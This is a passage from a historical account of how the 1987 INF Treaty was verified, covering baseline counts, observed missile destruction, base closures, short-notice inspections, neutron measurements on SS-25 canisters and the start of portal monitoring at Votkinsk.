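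If the explanation did not satisfy the inspector, the team leader could ask for a photograph. An escort took it with the inspectors' Polaroid camera and made two prints, one for each side. This let the host control what was photographed but kept it from later disputing what the picture showed. The inspectors attached a print to the report, along with the question and the answer.

The report then went to Washington or Moscow. Officials there could drop the matter, leaving it on record, or take it to the Special Verification Commission, the joint body in Geneva that dealt with compliance disputes. The inspectors could neither declare a violation nor order the host to open anything further.

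Limiting inspectors to facts had practical advantages. A Soviet colonel could sign a statement that a shed was 20 metres long and contained two launchers, but he could hardly have signed one accusing his government of breaking the treaty, and a report without his signature would have been weaker as shared evidence. The inspectors also saw only one site for one day. Only analysts in Washington, who could compare the report with satellite pictures, notices of missile movements and reports from other bases, could tell whether an odd building was a mistake on a diagram or part of a pattern.

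The restriction also protected the inspectors' working relations with their hosts. Lajoie told his teams that they had a limited job under one treaty and were not taking part in a clash between two world systems. The drawback was that political leaders had complete control over what happened to a troubling report. They could choose not to pursue an ambiguity if they wanted good relations, or exaggerate a small one if they wanted a quarrel.

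### What each side had declared

The baseline inspectors were to verify the numbers "as of the date of entry into force", 1 June 1988, and both sides issued new data for that date. The Memorandum of Understanding that the two leaders had signed in December 1987 gave figures for 1 November 1987, and the totals had changed since then. The November figures below come from Richter's breakdown of the memorandum, and the June figures from the official history, as published by the Federation of American Scientists.

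| Declared items | 1 November 1987 | 1 June 1988 | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Soviet missiles | 1,836 | 1,846 | +10 |
| American missiles | 859 | 846 | −13 |
| Soviet launchers | 851 | 825 | −26 |
| American launchers | 293 | 289 | −4 |

The June missile figures total 2,692, the number eventually destroyed. Newspapers kept printing older totals into the summer, so accounts from 1988 often disagree with later ones. The extra ten Soviet missiles were not in themselves a violation, because the production ban took effect only on 1 June. The new data could also correct mistakes in the old data, and the two governments had already exchanged notes in May to correct errors in the site diagrams.

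The number of Soviet sites is more confusing, because sources give 117, 130 and 133. Richter finds 133 in the November data, with 79 missile bases and 54 support facilities. The June update listed 130. Either side could close a site before the treaty entered into force without notifying the other, which may explain the difference. Lajoie's figure of 117 counts separate locations, which he said contained 133 "inspectable activities." A missile base and a repair shop in the same place would therefore count as two activities and one location.

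### Sixty days of counting

During July and August 1988, each side could conduct up to ten baseline inspections at once. Ten American teams had begun work by 5 July, and each had to be ready to visit two or three sites a week. Meanwhile, 70 Soviet inspectors had arrived at six sites in the western United States, including 22 who would stay at the plant in Magna as resident monitors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988).

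The pace increased as the teams gained experience. Lajoie told Soviet reporters on 31 July that the Americans had completed about 50 inspections. According to Medvedev's deputy, Colonel Nikolai Shabalin, they had completed 108 by 18 August, so they had averaged more than three a day since the end of July.

American inspectors made 114 baseline inspections covering 129 sites, the Federation of American Scientists reports: 79 missile bases, 19 storage facilities, 12 repair facilities, eight elimination facilities, six training facilities, three production facilities and two test ranges. The treaty kept baseline inspectors out of missile plants, so the three production facilities were ones that made launchers. One inspection could evidently cover two neighbouring sites, which would account for the difference of 15. Lajoie's figures for activities and locations differ by almost the same amount.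 The one site missing from the June list of 130 appears to be Votkinsk, which had no baseline inspection but where American monitors took up their posts in July.

The Soviets made 31 baseline inspections of American sites. Together, the two sides observed and recorded 7,681 items of the kinds listed in the memorandum, 90 fewer than the 7,771 in their June declarations. Some of the gap may be due to the destruction of missiles and equipment, which had begun before the baseline period ended.

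The work depended heavily on transport. In the 60 days, the Air Force flew 54 missions from Frankfurt to Moscow and 31 from Yokota to Ulan-Ude, and only five flights did not leave on schedule, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Critical Logistical Infrastructure*. At times fewer than 15 of the agency's 120 staff were at headquarters.

Lieutenant Tamara McKenna, a Coast Guard linguist, went in with the third team, which did not know how the first two had done. She had expected a stiff reception and was surprised by how far the Soviets went to show the inspectors everything. Her main difficulties were heat, dust, long bus rides and waiting at airports without knowing when she would leave. By late August the teams were tired, and some people had been away from home for two months or more.

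Three weeks after the campaign ended, Lajoie cautiously concluded that inspectors could visit a particular site for particular information and return more confident about compliance at that site. The baseline visits had made it risky to misstate what was at a declared base, because a team could go in and count what was there.

### Taking the SS-20 out of its canister

The inspectors also had to know that the declared dimensions were accurate. Under the search rules, a team could not open a container that was too small to hold any listed item. If the Soviet Union had overstated the length of its smallest missile stage, it could have hidden real stages in containers that the inspectors were not allowed to open. American teams also needed accurate dimensions to tell an SS-20 from a permitted missile.

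The Soviets at first refused to let anyone measure an SS-20 directly, saying that the missile became so unstable outside its climate-controlled canister that they never took it out. Glitman had heard something similar from his Soviet counterpart in Geneva. Verification of the technical data came up again in the talks that spring, and Shultz and Shevardnadze settled the issue in Geneva on 11 and 12 May. Their agreed minute allowed one special team from each country to visit the other's elimination sites and measure every type of missile the treaty covered. The accompanying documents specified which stages and pieces of equipment would count as the smallest items that inspectors could look for.

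Commander John Williams of the US Navy led the American team to six Soviet elimination sites, where it chose at random one missile, one launcher and one piece of related equipment of each type. Although the Soviets had seen some risk in moving the SS-20, their crews took one out of its canister and separated its two stages. The Americans then measured and weighed the stages with their own instruments. Lajoie called this "an impressively intrusive procedure".

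Williams's team did the same for the SS-4, SS-5, SS-12, SS-23 and the SSC-X-4, a cruise missile that the Soviet Union had tested but never deployed. It also measured canisters, transport vehicles and fuel tanks. Because the missiles were chosen at random, the Soviets could not easily prepare a misleading specimen, but measuring one missile of each type could not show how much the others varied. The team worked independently of the declared data and confirmed or corrected the figures in the memorandum.

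The American team's measurements became the standard for every later American inspection. Inspectors who found a canister in a shed could compare it with American measurements of a real missile, without relying on the Soviet declaration. A Soviet team measured the Pershings and the American cruise missile in the same way, and Soviet inspectors used those figures as their standard.

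## Watching missiles destroyed and bases closed

The destruction began while the baseline teams were still counting. On 22 July 1988 a Soviet crew blew up an SS-20 at Kapustin Yar, a missile test range in southern Russia. It was the first of the 2,692 missiles to be destroyed. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Elimination Inspections*, the two countries had named twelve sites for this work, with eight in the Soviet Union, three in the United States and one in West Germany.

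Neither side could destroy a missile or launcher at these sites unless the other's inspectors were present. Each side had to send inspectors, and the White House told the Senate that these were the only inspections a party was obliged to carry out. If attendance had been optional, one government could have delayed the other's programme by not sending inspectors.

### From the notice to the signed report

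According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Elimination Schedules*, a side planning to destroy missiles had to give at least 30 days' notice, with the place and the expected start and finish dates. The inspecting side then announced its team at least 72 hours before landing, compared with 16 hours for a baseline visit. The same message named the site, because surprise had no value.

The inspectors received a schedule of the work on arrival and compared it with the notice. Just before the destruction, one of them recorded the type and number of items, using that summer's reference measurements as a guide. Unlike the baseline teams, they could also look inside a launch canister that the host said held a missile. Otherwise the host could have destroyed an empty canister, counted it as a missile and kept the real one.

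Lajoie led a team to Kapustin Yar in August 1988 and found both ends of the canister open for measuring. When a rainstorm broke, several inspectors stepped inside it to keep dry. Four years earlier, when he was army attaché in Moscow, Lajoie would have been in serious trouble for coming within 100 miles of the site.

The inspectors withdrew to a safe distance for the explosion, then went back to check that nothing usable was left. If a crew departed from the agreed procedure, Richter notes, the inspectors could remind the escorts of the need for strict compliance. The inspection team leader and a host representative both had to confirm in writing what the crew had destroyed. The inspectors could decline to sign, and Lajoie's teams signed only when they were completely satisfied. The owner then had 48 hours to report the change through the risk reduction centers, and the missile counted as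 eliminated only after that report.

### Burning, sawing and blasting

The *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems* (Federation of American Scientists, 1987) sets out the agreed procedures for each type of missile and vehicle. They were meant to let inspectors count reliably and to prevent anyone from restoring the weapons.

The US Army bolted the stages of its Pershing missiles to a stand and fired the motors until the solid fuel had burned away. A factory could in principle have refilled the empty casings, so the Army crushed them and buried the remains on its own land. Because burning a motor on a stand is also an engine test, the protocol banned measuring instruments. An inspector had to check for them and then keep the stage in sight until the fire was out. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Vice President George Bush and almost a hundred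 journalists watched twelve Soviet inspectors at work during the first burning, on 8 September 1988 at the Longhorn ammunition plant in Texas.

Cruise missiles were simpler to destroy. At Davis-Monthan Air Force Base in Arizona, crews drained the fuel, sawed each airframe in half lengthwise and cut off the wings and tail. They usually worked for 48 hours straight over a weekend, and then the Soviet inspectors went home until the next batch was ready.

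At Kapustin Yar, Soviet crews blew up SS-20s inside their canisters. The protocol required the crews to burn, crush or blow up any fuel, nozzles or motor casings that survived the blast. The older SS-4 and SS-5 had propellant tanks instead of solid-fuel motors, so crews at Lesnaya in Byelorussia cut off their nozzles and cut the tanks in two.

The treaty also required both sides to eliminate their launchers, though their obligations differed. Crews removed the mechanism that raised and fired the missile, then cut the mechanism's parts in half away from the factory assembly joints, which the White House said made reassembly much harder. The Americans then cut the chassis of each Pershing II and cruise missile launcher in half. The Soviets had only to cut at least 78 centimetres off the back of an SS-20 launcher's chassis and remove its supports and mountings, so most of the vehicle survived.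 Turning it back into a launcher would have required a new launching mechanism, however, and the treaty banned the production of launchers.

The treaty also allowed each side to destroy up to 100 intermediate-range missiles in the first six months by launching them. The United States declined because of the cost and complexity. The Soviet Union fired 72 SS-20s from Chita and Kansk in Siberia. Since the treaty banned flight tests, the protocol restricted these launches to keep them from serving as tests. Launches had to be at least six hours apart, and each missile had to fire all its stages and fly to an existing impact area. Neither side could use the missiles as targets for missile defences or collect data from them, apart from unencrypted signals needed for safety.

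All 72 missiles launched on time, according to Lajoie, and the crews needed none of the standby missiles. No rule could have stopped Soviet commanders from learning that much about the SS-20's reliability, but the knowledge was of little use because the force would be gone within three years.

There were a few exceptions to destruction under observation. Each side could disable up to 15 missiles, 15 canisters and 15 launchers and put them on display. If an accident destroyed a missile, the owner had to report it within 48 hours, and the other side could inspect the spot.

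### The warheads that survived

Before a missile reached the destruction site, its owner could remove the nuclear warhead and guidance equipment. Crews then crushed the empty front section. On the SS-20, that section included the re-entry vehicles, the shells that protect warheads as they fall back through the atmosphere.

Inspectors did not follow the warheads into storage or watch any being dismantled, so they could not establish how many warheads the missiles had carried, where the warheads went or whether they were put on other weapons. Fully loaded, the 654 SS-20s alone would have carried 1,962 warheads.

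The White House gave the Senate three reasons for exempting warheads and guidance sets from destruction. Destroying them would be pointless unless the treaty also banned the manufacture of new ones. Such a ban would be extremely hard to verify because warheads are small. The United States also wanted to keep the nuclear material. The Texas Observer (1988) reported that Washington had asked for the exemption and also feared that Soviet observers would learn too much about American warhead design.

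The United States needed nuclear material for its weapons. *The Washington Summit*, which the Los Angeles Times published on the day of the signing, reported that the country had produced no new uranium for weapons since 1964 and had sharply reduced its plutonium production since the 1970s. It maintained its stockpile partly by recycling old warheads. Robert Alvarez of the Environmental Policy Institute, a Washington research group, warned that if a later treaty halved strategic weapons, the Pentagon would be "awash in plutonium" and free to build weapons that neither treaty covered.

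Frank von Hippel, a Princeton professor who was working with Soviet scientists on ways to verify warhead destruction, called the treaty's exclusion of warheads "a definite omission". But he agreed with the administration that destroying them made no sense while both countries could make more. He wanted to stop production as well. The administration refused, arguing that the Soviet Union could outproduce the United States and that the United States needed new plants to expand its arsenal as planned.

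Leaving out warheads did little harm to the treaty's purpose. A stored warhead threatened nobody in Europe without a missile to carry it, and missiles were large enough for inspectors to count. But the treaty did not reduce either country's stock of nuclear explosives, and its inspectors gained no experience in verifying such a reduction.

### Equal warheads and unequal cuts

Both sides had to eliminate all the missiles the treaty covered, but each worried that the other would gain a temporary advantage by destroying its missiles more slowly. The negotiators therefore set interim limits on intermediate-range forces, which applied from the start of November 1990, 29 months after the treaty entered into force. They expressed the limits in warheads because an SS-20 carried three, while the Pershing II, the American cruise missile and the older Soviet missiles carried one each.

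| Forces limited | Most warheads allowed | Most SS-20s or SS-20 launchers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Deployed launchers | 171 | 57 |
| Deployed missiles | 180 | 60 |
| All launchers | 200 | 66 |
| All missiles | 200 | 66 |

The last column is the warhead limit divided by three, rounded down. Each missile was counted as carrying the maximum number of warheads for its type, regardless of how many it carried, so nobody had to look inside one to apply the rule.

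The effect is clearest in the limit on all missiles. In June 1988 the United States had 677 intermediate-range missiles, each counted as one warhead. The Soviet Union had 654 SS-20s, counted as three warheads each, and 155 older missiles, counted as one each, for a total of 2,117 warheads. To reach 200 warheads, the United States had to remove 477 from its count, or about 70 per cent, and the Soviet Union 1,917, or about 91 per cent. The Soviet Union could keep at most 66 SS-20s, so it had to destroy at least 588.

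Equal cuts in missiles would have left the Soviet Union with far more warheads than the United States. If each side had destroyed 477 missiles, and all the Soviet missiles destroyed had been SS-20s, the United States would have had 200 warheads left. The Soviet Union would have had 531 warheads on its remaining 177 SS-20s, as well as all its older missiles.

Both countries left much of the destruction until late. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet Union still had 200 SS-20s at the end of May 1990 and had to destroy at least 134 of them in the next five months. The United States had 351 missiles left and had to destroy at least 151.

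### The timetable and the totals

The shorter-range missiles had an earlier deadline, 30 November 1989, and stricter rules. Only the Soviet Union had such missiles in service, and the United States wanted them out of action quickly. Within 90 days of the treaty's entry into force, each side had to move its deployed missiles and all their launchers to the destruction sites. The missiles and launchers had to go to separate sites at least 1,000 kilometres apart, so that no unit could reunite them before they were destroyed.

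Intermediate-range missiles had to leave their bases in complete units, such as a Pershing battery or an SS-20 regiment. This made removals easier to check, but it also meant that the United States destroyed its missiles in bursts, with quiet months in between.

| Missile | Number destroyed | Main method | Last one destroyed |
|---|---:|---|---|
| **Soviet** | | | |
| SS-20 | 654 | Explosion; 72 by launching | 12 May 1991 |
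| SS-4 | 149 | Cutting | 22 May 1990 |
| SS-5 | 6 | Cutting | 16 August 1989 |
| SSC-X-4 cruise missile | 80 | Cutting | By the end of May 1989 |
| SS-12 | 718 | Explosion | 25 July 1989 |
| SS-23 | 239 | Explosion | 27 October 1989 |
| **American** | | | |
| Pershing II | 234 | Burning and crushing | 6 May 1991 |
| Ground-launched cruise missile | 443 | Sawing | 1 May 1991 |
| Pershing IA | 169 | Burning and crushing | 6 July 1989 |

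The State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* dates the destruction of the last SS-20 a day earlier, to 11 May. Soviet crews destroyed the last launchers and transport vehicles at Sarny, in Ukraine, on 28 May 1991, a few days before the three-year deadline.

The missiles themselves had to be eliminated 15 days before that limit so that the United States had time to take home and destroy the re-entry vehicles it had supplied for West Germany's Pershing IAs. West Germany had promised to give up those missiles, but only after the two superpowers had destroyed their own.

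In all, the On-Site Inspection Agency sent 129 teams to watch Soviet eliminations and provided 64 escort teams for Soviet inspectors at the American ones.

### Closing the bases

The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Closeout Inspections* lists three conditions for closing a base: the owner had to remove all the banned missiles, launchers and associated equipment, demolish or dismantle the structures that supported them, and stop all related activity, including training, repair and storage. The owner gave 30 days' notice of the closing date, and the other side then had 60 days to inspect. If the other side did not inspect, the base still counted as closed. In practice, both countries inspected every site that the other declared closed.

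At Novosysoyevka, an SS-12 base near the Pacific coast, the process began on 1 July 1988, the day the first American inspectors landed in Moscow. Under the rule on separation, the base's launchers and missiles went to different sites. One train carried 14 launchers and four transport vehicles 7,200 kilometres to Stan'kovo in Byelorussia that day, and another took 20 missiles 4,200 kilometres to Saryozek in Kazakhstan. The remaining 17 missiles left within a week.

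Soviet newspapers covered the departure. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Routine Closeout Inspections*, the battery commander, Major Kostitsyn, admitted to "complex feelings" and hoped to enter a military academy. The base commander, Colonel Viktor Korshikov, was to stay on as chief escort at the site. He showed a reporter the buildings and trucks that the inspectors could examine, and promised that the Americans would find no missiles.

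Lieutenant Colonel Nicholas Troyan's ten inspectors arrived on 1 October and stayed for 24 hours. They had already spent about two weeks at Saryozek watching crews destroy SS-12s, perhaps including some from Novosysoyevka, and another two weeks at Kansk watching SS-20 launches. The Federation of American Scientists reports that they had travelled more than 37,000 kilometres by the time they returned to Washington.

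Novosysoyevka had no special structures to demolish, because only the intermediate-range missiles used them. At an SS-20 base, the owner had to take down the fixed launcher shelters and then dig up or blow up their foundations. The wreckage had to stay visible to satellites for six months, or until inspectors had seen it. Without this rule, the owner could have built over the site before anyone could check what lay underneath. The rule also let the other side confirm the demolition by satellite if it chose not to send a team. At Zasimovichi in Byelorussia, which closed in June 1990, American inspectors stood on the rubble of a launch pad.

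In June 1988, before inspections began, the Soviet Union listed 16 sites and the United States listed five as having no banned missiles or equipment. A single visit to each served as both baseline and closeout inspection. One was the Soviet SS-12 base at Hranice in Czechoslovakia. The missiles had left in March, and the Czechoslovak army had already taken over the barracks. American inspectors went through the buildings, made random checks on the new unit's vehicles and visited a former firing position, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

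A closed base could house other armed units or other missiles. With 30 days' notice, the Soviet Union could convert an SS-20 base for the permitted SS-25, but it still had to meet all the conditions for closing the SS-20 base. American inspectors kept the right to return at short notice and check which missile was there.

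## Returning at short notice

Inspectors kept the right to return for ten years after the last missiles were destroyed. From the end of August 1988 until May 2001, a team of up to ten could fly in and ask to see almost any site on the treaty's list, whether it still held missiles or had already closed. The exceptions were missile factories and sites where crews were still destroying missiles.

### From landing to arrival

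The timetable was much the same as for a baseline visit, except that the team leader had to name the site within 24 hours of landing instead of 48. The host got at least 16 hours' notice of the landing, and the leader named the site at least four hours after landing, so the host knew an inspection was coming at least 20 hours before it learned the site. The notice also narrowed the possibilities, because it gave the airport of entry and each airport served a fixed list of sites. A team landing in Moscow could choose among 72 sites in the western Soviet Union, according to *INF Short-Notice Inspections*, a chapter of the official American history.

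From the time set for naming the site, the host again had one hour to stop banned items from leaving and nine hours to get the inspectors there. The nine-hour limit gave the inspections their name. Both countries kept aircraft ready because no other transport could cover the distances in time. The farthest site from Moscow was Bayram-Ali in Turkmenistan.

The *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, which the two sides signed in December 1989, kept the freeze on movement in force after the inspectors arrived and during the opening briefing. The team leader then had to assign at least one group of inspectors to check departing vehicles. A banned missile that was at the site when the freeze began therefore could not lawfully leave before an inspector had a chance to look at it.

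The Federation of American Scientists reports that no inspection in the first three years ran past the usual 24 hours. The inspectors had to leave the country within a day afterwards, whereas a baseline team could go straight to another site.

At a working base, the inspectors followed the baseline routine. At a closed base, which should have had no missiles, the host had to do more of the work. Its staff took any measurements the inspectors wanted. If the inspectors found a covered object as large as the smallest banned item, the host had to show that it was something else, for instance by pulling back part of the cover or weighing the object.

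In December 1988, after a closeout inspection of a cruise missile site at Jelgava in Latvia, a local reporter in Riga asked Lajoie whether the Americans would be back. According to *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, from the same official history, he answered that they probably would, "but infrequently", because the missiles were gone and the bases were empty.

Three years later the Soviet Union was gone too, and its INF sites lay in six countries. The State Department had to arrange new airports of entry in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan, which had one site each, chose not to take part in inspections of their own.

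### Twenty visits a year

Each side could make 185 short-notice inspections over the thirteen years. The treaty set the quotas by "calendar year", which the two governments agreed to count from 1 June, the date of entry into force. The first year's 20 inspections had to fit into nine months because they could not begin until the baseline period was over. Each side had still used all 60 of its permitted inspections by June 1991. Neither side could use more than half of a year's quota in any one allied country, so West Germany could receive at most ten Soviet inspections a year.

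A simple illustrative calculation gives a rough idea of how much 20 visits could deter, though it does not describe how American planners chose their sites. If the Soviet Union hid banned missiles at one of its 130 declared sites, and American inspectors picked 20 different sites at random each year, the chance of a visit to that site in any one year would be 20/130, or about 15 per cent. The chance of missing it three years running would be (110/130)³, or about 61 per cent, which leaves a 39 per cent chance of at least one visit.

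| Treaty years | Visits a year | Total visits | Chance of a visit to one given site in a year | Chance of at least one visit since 1988 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| June 1988 to May 1991 | 20 | 60 | 15% | 39% |
| June 1991 to May 1996 | 15 | 75 | 12% | 67% |
| June 1996 to May 2001 | 10 | 50 | 8% | 78% |

These figures depend on the assumptions. The 130 sites include Votkinsk and the eight elimination sites, which were exempt, and without them the yearly chance rises to about 17 per cent. If the inspectors had never gone back to a site, 60 visits would have covered 46 per cent of the list in three years. But a government that knew this could have moved its missiles to a site the inspectors had already visited, so it made sense to keep every site open to inspection.

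Faced with a 15 per cent risk of exposure, a government that cared only about expected gains would cheat unless it thought the harm from exposure would be more than six and a half times the benefit of a year of cheating. That harm could have been large, because the United States could have withdrawn from the treaty at six months' notice. Hiding missiles at more sites would also have increased the risk. With missiles at five of the 130 sites, the chance that inspectors would visit at least one of them in a year rises to 57 per cent.

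Each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year, but this quota could cover a larger share of the American sites. The United States had only 31, so if the Soviets had picked sites at random, each would have had about a 65 per cent chance of being inspected in a given year. The Soviet Union had four times as many sites, so the Americans had more reason to choose carefully which ones to visit.

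Intelligence could improve the odds. If satellite pictures or other reports had narrowed the search to 40 sites, and the site in violation was among them, 20 visits to those sites would have had a 50 per cent chance of reaching it. If the reports were wrong, the chance would have been zero. Baker and colleagues had recommended in 1983 that planners guard against that mistake by mixing random and targeted visits. With 12 visits to the 40 suspicious sites and eight to the other 90, the chance would have been 30 per cent if the intelligence was right and about 9 per cent if it was wrong.

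Inspectors could reach the right site and still miss the missile if the host had moved it before they arrived. If the host managed this half the time, the yearly chance of discovery would fall from 15 per cent to less than 8. The freeze on movement was meant to prevent this, but the host had up to an hour to impose it and was the only one enforcing it on the ground until the team arrived. Still, the United States knew which base to watch and during which hours. A large vehicle leaving in that time would have been suspicious if a satellite detected it, and moving a missile in a hurry would have involved more people in the secret.

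None of this arithmetic applies to a missile hidden somewhere off the list, where the chance of a short-notice inspection was zero.

### SS-25s at old SS-20 bases

An empty base was fairly easy to check, because any missile there was evidence of a violation, but a converted base was harder. During the negotiations, the Soviet Union said that it would convert some of its SS-20 bases for the SS-25, whose range of about 10,500 kilometres put it outside the treaty. Like the SS-20, the SS-25 travelled in a sealed launch canister, and the Americans worried that an SS-25 canister might have an SS-20 inside.

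A converted base would have been a convenient place to hide an SS-20, because its missile crews, repair vehicles and exercises were all legal. The launchers differed, and the Memorandum of Agreement accepted six axles as one way to recognise an SS-20 launcher at the factory that had made it, but counting axles identified only the vehicle, not the missile in its tube.

Inspectors also could not rely on their ordinary right to weigh or look into large containers. If the host declared that a canister held a permitted missile, they could examine only the outside. The Soviet Union had reason to want this exception because the SS-25 was one of its newest strategic weapons and the treaty did not limit it.

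The two missiles did differ in one way that inspectors could detect through the canister wall. The SS-25 carried one nuclear warhead and the SS-20 carried three. After considerable discussion, the Soviet Union agreed to let inspectors measure the neutrons coming from the canister. This was the treaty's only verification measure to deal with the nuclear parts of the weapons, according to *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a conference paper from Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory.

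### Why one warhead looks different from three

Nuclear warheads usually contain plutonium, and a small share of plutonium atoms split without any outside trigger. Each split releases fast neutrons, some of which pass through the missile's skin and the canister, where a detector outside can count them. The count depends on how much plutonium there is, what materials surround it and how far it is from the detector.

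Neutron readings from a single warhead should be highest close to it and fall with distance. Three warheads grouped around the missile's centre line should produce more neutrons in total and spread them over a different area. Contour maps of readings taken at many points under the canister should therefore differ between the two missiles. Warheads of different designs can emit different numbers of neutrons, so the two sides could not assume that an SS-20 would read three times as high as an SS-25 and had to measure real missiles.

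### The benchmark of 1989

In the summer of 1989 Commander Williams, whose team had measured the Soviet missiles a year earlier, took another special team to two Soviet bases, one with SS-20s and the other with SS-25s. Under the agreed procedure, the Soviets presented nine canisters of each type and the Americans chose two of each. Soviet staff then took the readings with American detectors while the Americans watched.

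The staff took readings on a horizontal plane four metres square, no more than half a metre below the canister and centred near the point where the neutrons were strongest. A half-metre grid on this square has 81 crossing points. They measured at the 57 that were accessible under both types of missile, and at up to 24 more by agreement. They also measured at nine points along the top of the canister and seven on a vertical line beside it. They took two readings at each point. If these differed by more than 30 per cent they took a third, and if that matched neither of the others they recalibrated the detector. For each type of missile, the benchmark at each point was the average for the two missiles of that type.

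The Americans then chose one SS-20 canister and one SS-25 canister for the Soviets to open, and looked inside. Without this step, the comparison would have depended on Soviet labels. If the Soviets had put an SS-20 in one of the "SS-25" canisters, its readings would have become part of the standard for a permitted missile.

Each side also had to trust the detector. The Soviets could worry that it recorded more than it should, and the Americans could worry that someone would tamper with it. The Americans therefore brought three detectors, and the Soviets picked one to buy and study for 30 days before deciding whether to allow the type. The Soviets could also partly dismantle the other two in front of the Americans, who could test them afterwards. Between inspections, the detectors stayed in American tamper-proof containers in the jointly locked store at the airport. An arriving team had up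 to four hours to check the containers and the detectors. If all the containers showed signs of tampering, the inspectors could have the Soviets examine a detector they had brought with them and then use that one.

### The 50 per cent rule

At a converted base, the inspection team used a much shorter version of the same measurement:

1. The team calibrated the detector against a standard neutron source.
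2. It chose up to ten of the benchmark points below the canister and up to four along the top.
3. It obtained two readings at each point, with the same 30 per cent check as before, and averaged them.
4. It compared each average with the SS-25 benchmark for that point.
5. If every result was within 50 per cent of the benchmark, the missile counted as permitted. If any result was further off, the Soviets had to open the canister.
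6. After the team had measured all the canisters, it picked one for the Soviets to open regardless of the readings.

If the benchmark at a measurement point was 100 counts, for example, any result from 50 to 150 passed. A canister with a result of 160 at that point failed, even if its other thirteen results passed.

The margin of 50 per cent was less generous than it sounds, because the inspectors needed only one bad result out of as many as fourteen. The consequences of a false alarm were also mild. If an SS-25 gave an odd reading, a Soviet crew only had to remove the canister's front cover and open the portholes in its front section so that the inspectors could see which missile was inside. The reading did not put the Soviet Union in violation of the treaty.

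The shorter list of points probably also helped inspectors finish within the 24-hour limit. At a base with nine canisters, taking two readings at each of fourteen points per canister would mean 252 readings. Using the 57 main points of the benchmark grid would have meant more than a thousand.

The random opening compensated for a weakness in the neutron test, which was sensitive to the number of warheads and identified the missile only indirectly. An SS-20 carrying one warhead instead of three might have come closer to the SS-25 benchmark. If one such missile had passed the test among nine canisters, the inspectors would have had a one in nine chance of opening its canister. With three such missiles, they would have had a one in three chance of finding one. The freeze left another gap because, as worded, it applied only to items covered by the treaty. A launcher supposedly carrying an SS-25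 could apparently drive away before the inspectors arrived. In either case, the Soviet Union would have taken a considerable risk for a few missiles when it could legally build more SS-25s.

### What the measurement gave away

The inspectors needed to know only whether a canister held an SS-20, and the procedure told them little about how an SS-25 warhead worked. The detector counted neutrons at a few agreed points. Recording the energies of gamma rays, which nuclear material also emits, could have shown much more about what the warhead was made of. The inspectors did not have to interpret the neutron counts, because they only compared them with earlier counts from a missile whose type both sides had confirmed.

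The benchmark revealed more. It covered up to 97 points on each missile, and the Americans kept a copy of the results. Their analysts could presumably have estimated roughly where the warheads sat and how strongly they emitted neutrons. Those estimates would not have given them a warhead design, and the Soviet Union evidently accepted this disclosure to keep most of its canisters closed.

### Opening the roofs

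Inspectors could take their detectors only to bases on the treaty's list. The Soviet Union could also keep SS-25s at bases that had never held SS-20s, and the treaty gave inspectors no right to visit those. For these bases the negotiators relied on satellites and on requests to open the garage roofs.

The United States could make up to six such requests a year. The Soviets had six hours to bring the missiles out and could put them away twelve hours after the request, so the missiles were on view for at least six hours. The Americans could time a request to coincide with a satellite pass. Only one base at a time had to comply.

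A photograph could show how many launchers were at the base and whether any looked like SS-20 launchers, which were not allowed there, but not what was inside a canister. Six hours was also long enough to drive a forbidden launcher into the nearest forest, although it would then have been on the road when the Americans had reason to be looking. Opening the roofs was therefore a weaker check than the neutron test, but it allowed some scrutiny of places the inspectors could not enter.

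The measure was to end when a treaty limiting strategic weapons entered into force, or after three years at the latest. The negotiators apparently expected monitoring of the SS-25 to continue under the new treaty. But the right to have the roofs opened expired in June 1991, and the new treaty, START, did not enter into force until December 1994.

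## Watching the gates of the Votkinsk missile plant

The United States could use neutron detectors and open roofs to check SS-25s already in service. At Votkinsk, American inspectors checked them as they left the factory. The city of 100,000 people, about 1,000 kilometres from Moscow, was closed to foreigners. Its missile plant had assembled three of the banned types, the SS-12, SS-20 and SS-23, and was still assembling the SS-25.

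### A difference of 20 centimetres

The SS-25 had three stages and the SS-20 had two, but nobody could count the stages from outside a closed railcar. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the missiles had similar first stages, and the plant shipped both types in similar canisters and railcars. The SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07 metres. Lajoie put the difference at no more than six inches, but by these figures it was nearly eight.

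Article VI of the treaty (Nuclear Threat Initiative, *INF Treaty Text*, 1987) banned the production of SS-20 stages but let each country build a permitted missile with one stage that was "outwardly similar to, but not interchangeable with" a stage of a banned missile. The SS-25's first stage used this exception, so its second stage had to look different from the SS-20's. By measuring the second stage, inspectors could check both that a missile was not an SS-20 and that the SS-25 itself complied with the treaty.

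As at the converted bases, the obvious way to cheat was to put an SS-20 in an SS-25 canister. Lajoie described a more elaborate trick, in which workers would first slide the SS-20 into a sleeve made to look like the body of an SS-25. An inspector who looked into the open canister might then see nothing wrong. Lajoie doubted that anyone would try this at the one place in the Soviet Union where 30 Americans lived permanently, but he wanted to be able to rule it out.

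### The right to stay

The two governments agreed on resident inspectors because occasional visits were not enough. Lajoie recalled that the Americans had insisted on them. But according to the Federation of American Scientists, Soviet negotiators proposed much of the monitoring method, including devices that could image a missile inside a loaded railcar. Two years after the treaty was signed, such a device caused the most serious dispute at either of the monitored plants.

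Article XI allowed monitoring of any plant that assembled a missile with a stage resembling one from a banned solid-fuel missile, so the Soviet Union could not have avoided monitoring by moving SS-25 assembly from Votkinsk to another plant. For reciprocity, Soviet inspectors could monitor the plant in Magna, Utah, although it no longer made anything of the kind.

Both countries had this right for thirteen years. It would lapse sooner if, after the second year, neither country assembled such a missile for twelve consecutive months, and it would revive if assembly resumed. Only the Soviet Union was making one, so it could in effect have sent the Americans home by stopping production of the SS-25 for a year. The Americans stayed for the full thirteen years, and The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* notes that START later extended their mission.

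### The compound outside the fence

Colonel Douglas Englund of the US Army reached Votkinsk on 2 July 1988 and took charge of 24 inspectors. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*, they lived at first in a city hotel and travelled 15 kilometres to the plant by bus. They could not enter the plant. Their compound covered about two and a half acres and stood 50 yards from the main gate, beside the railway line and the road.

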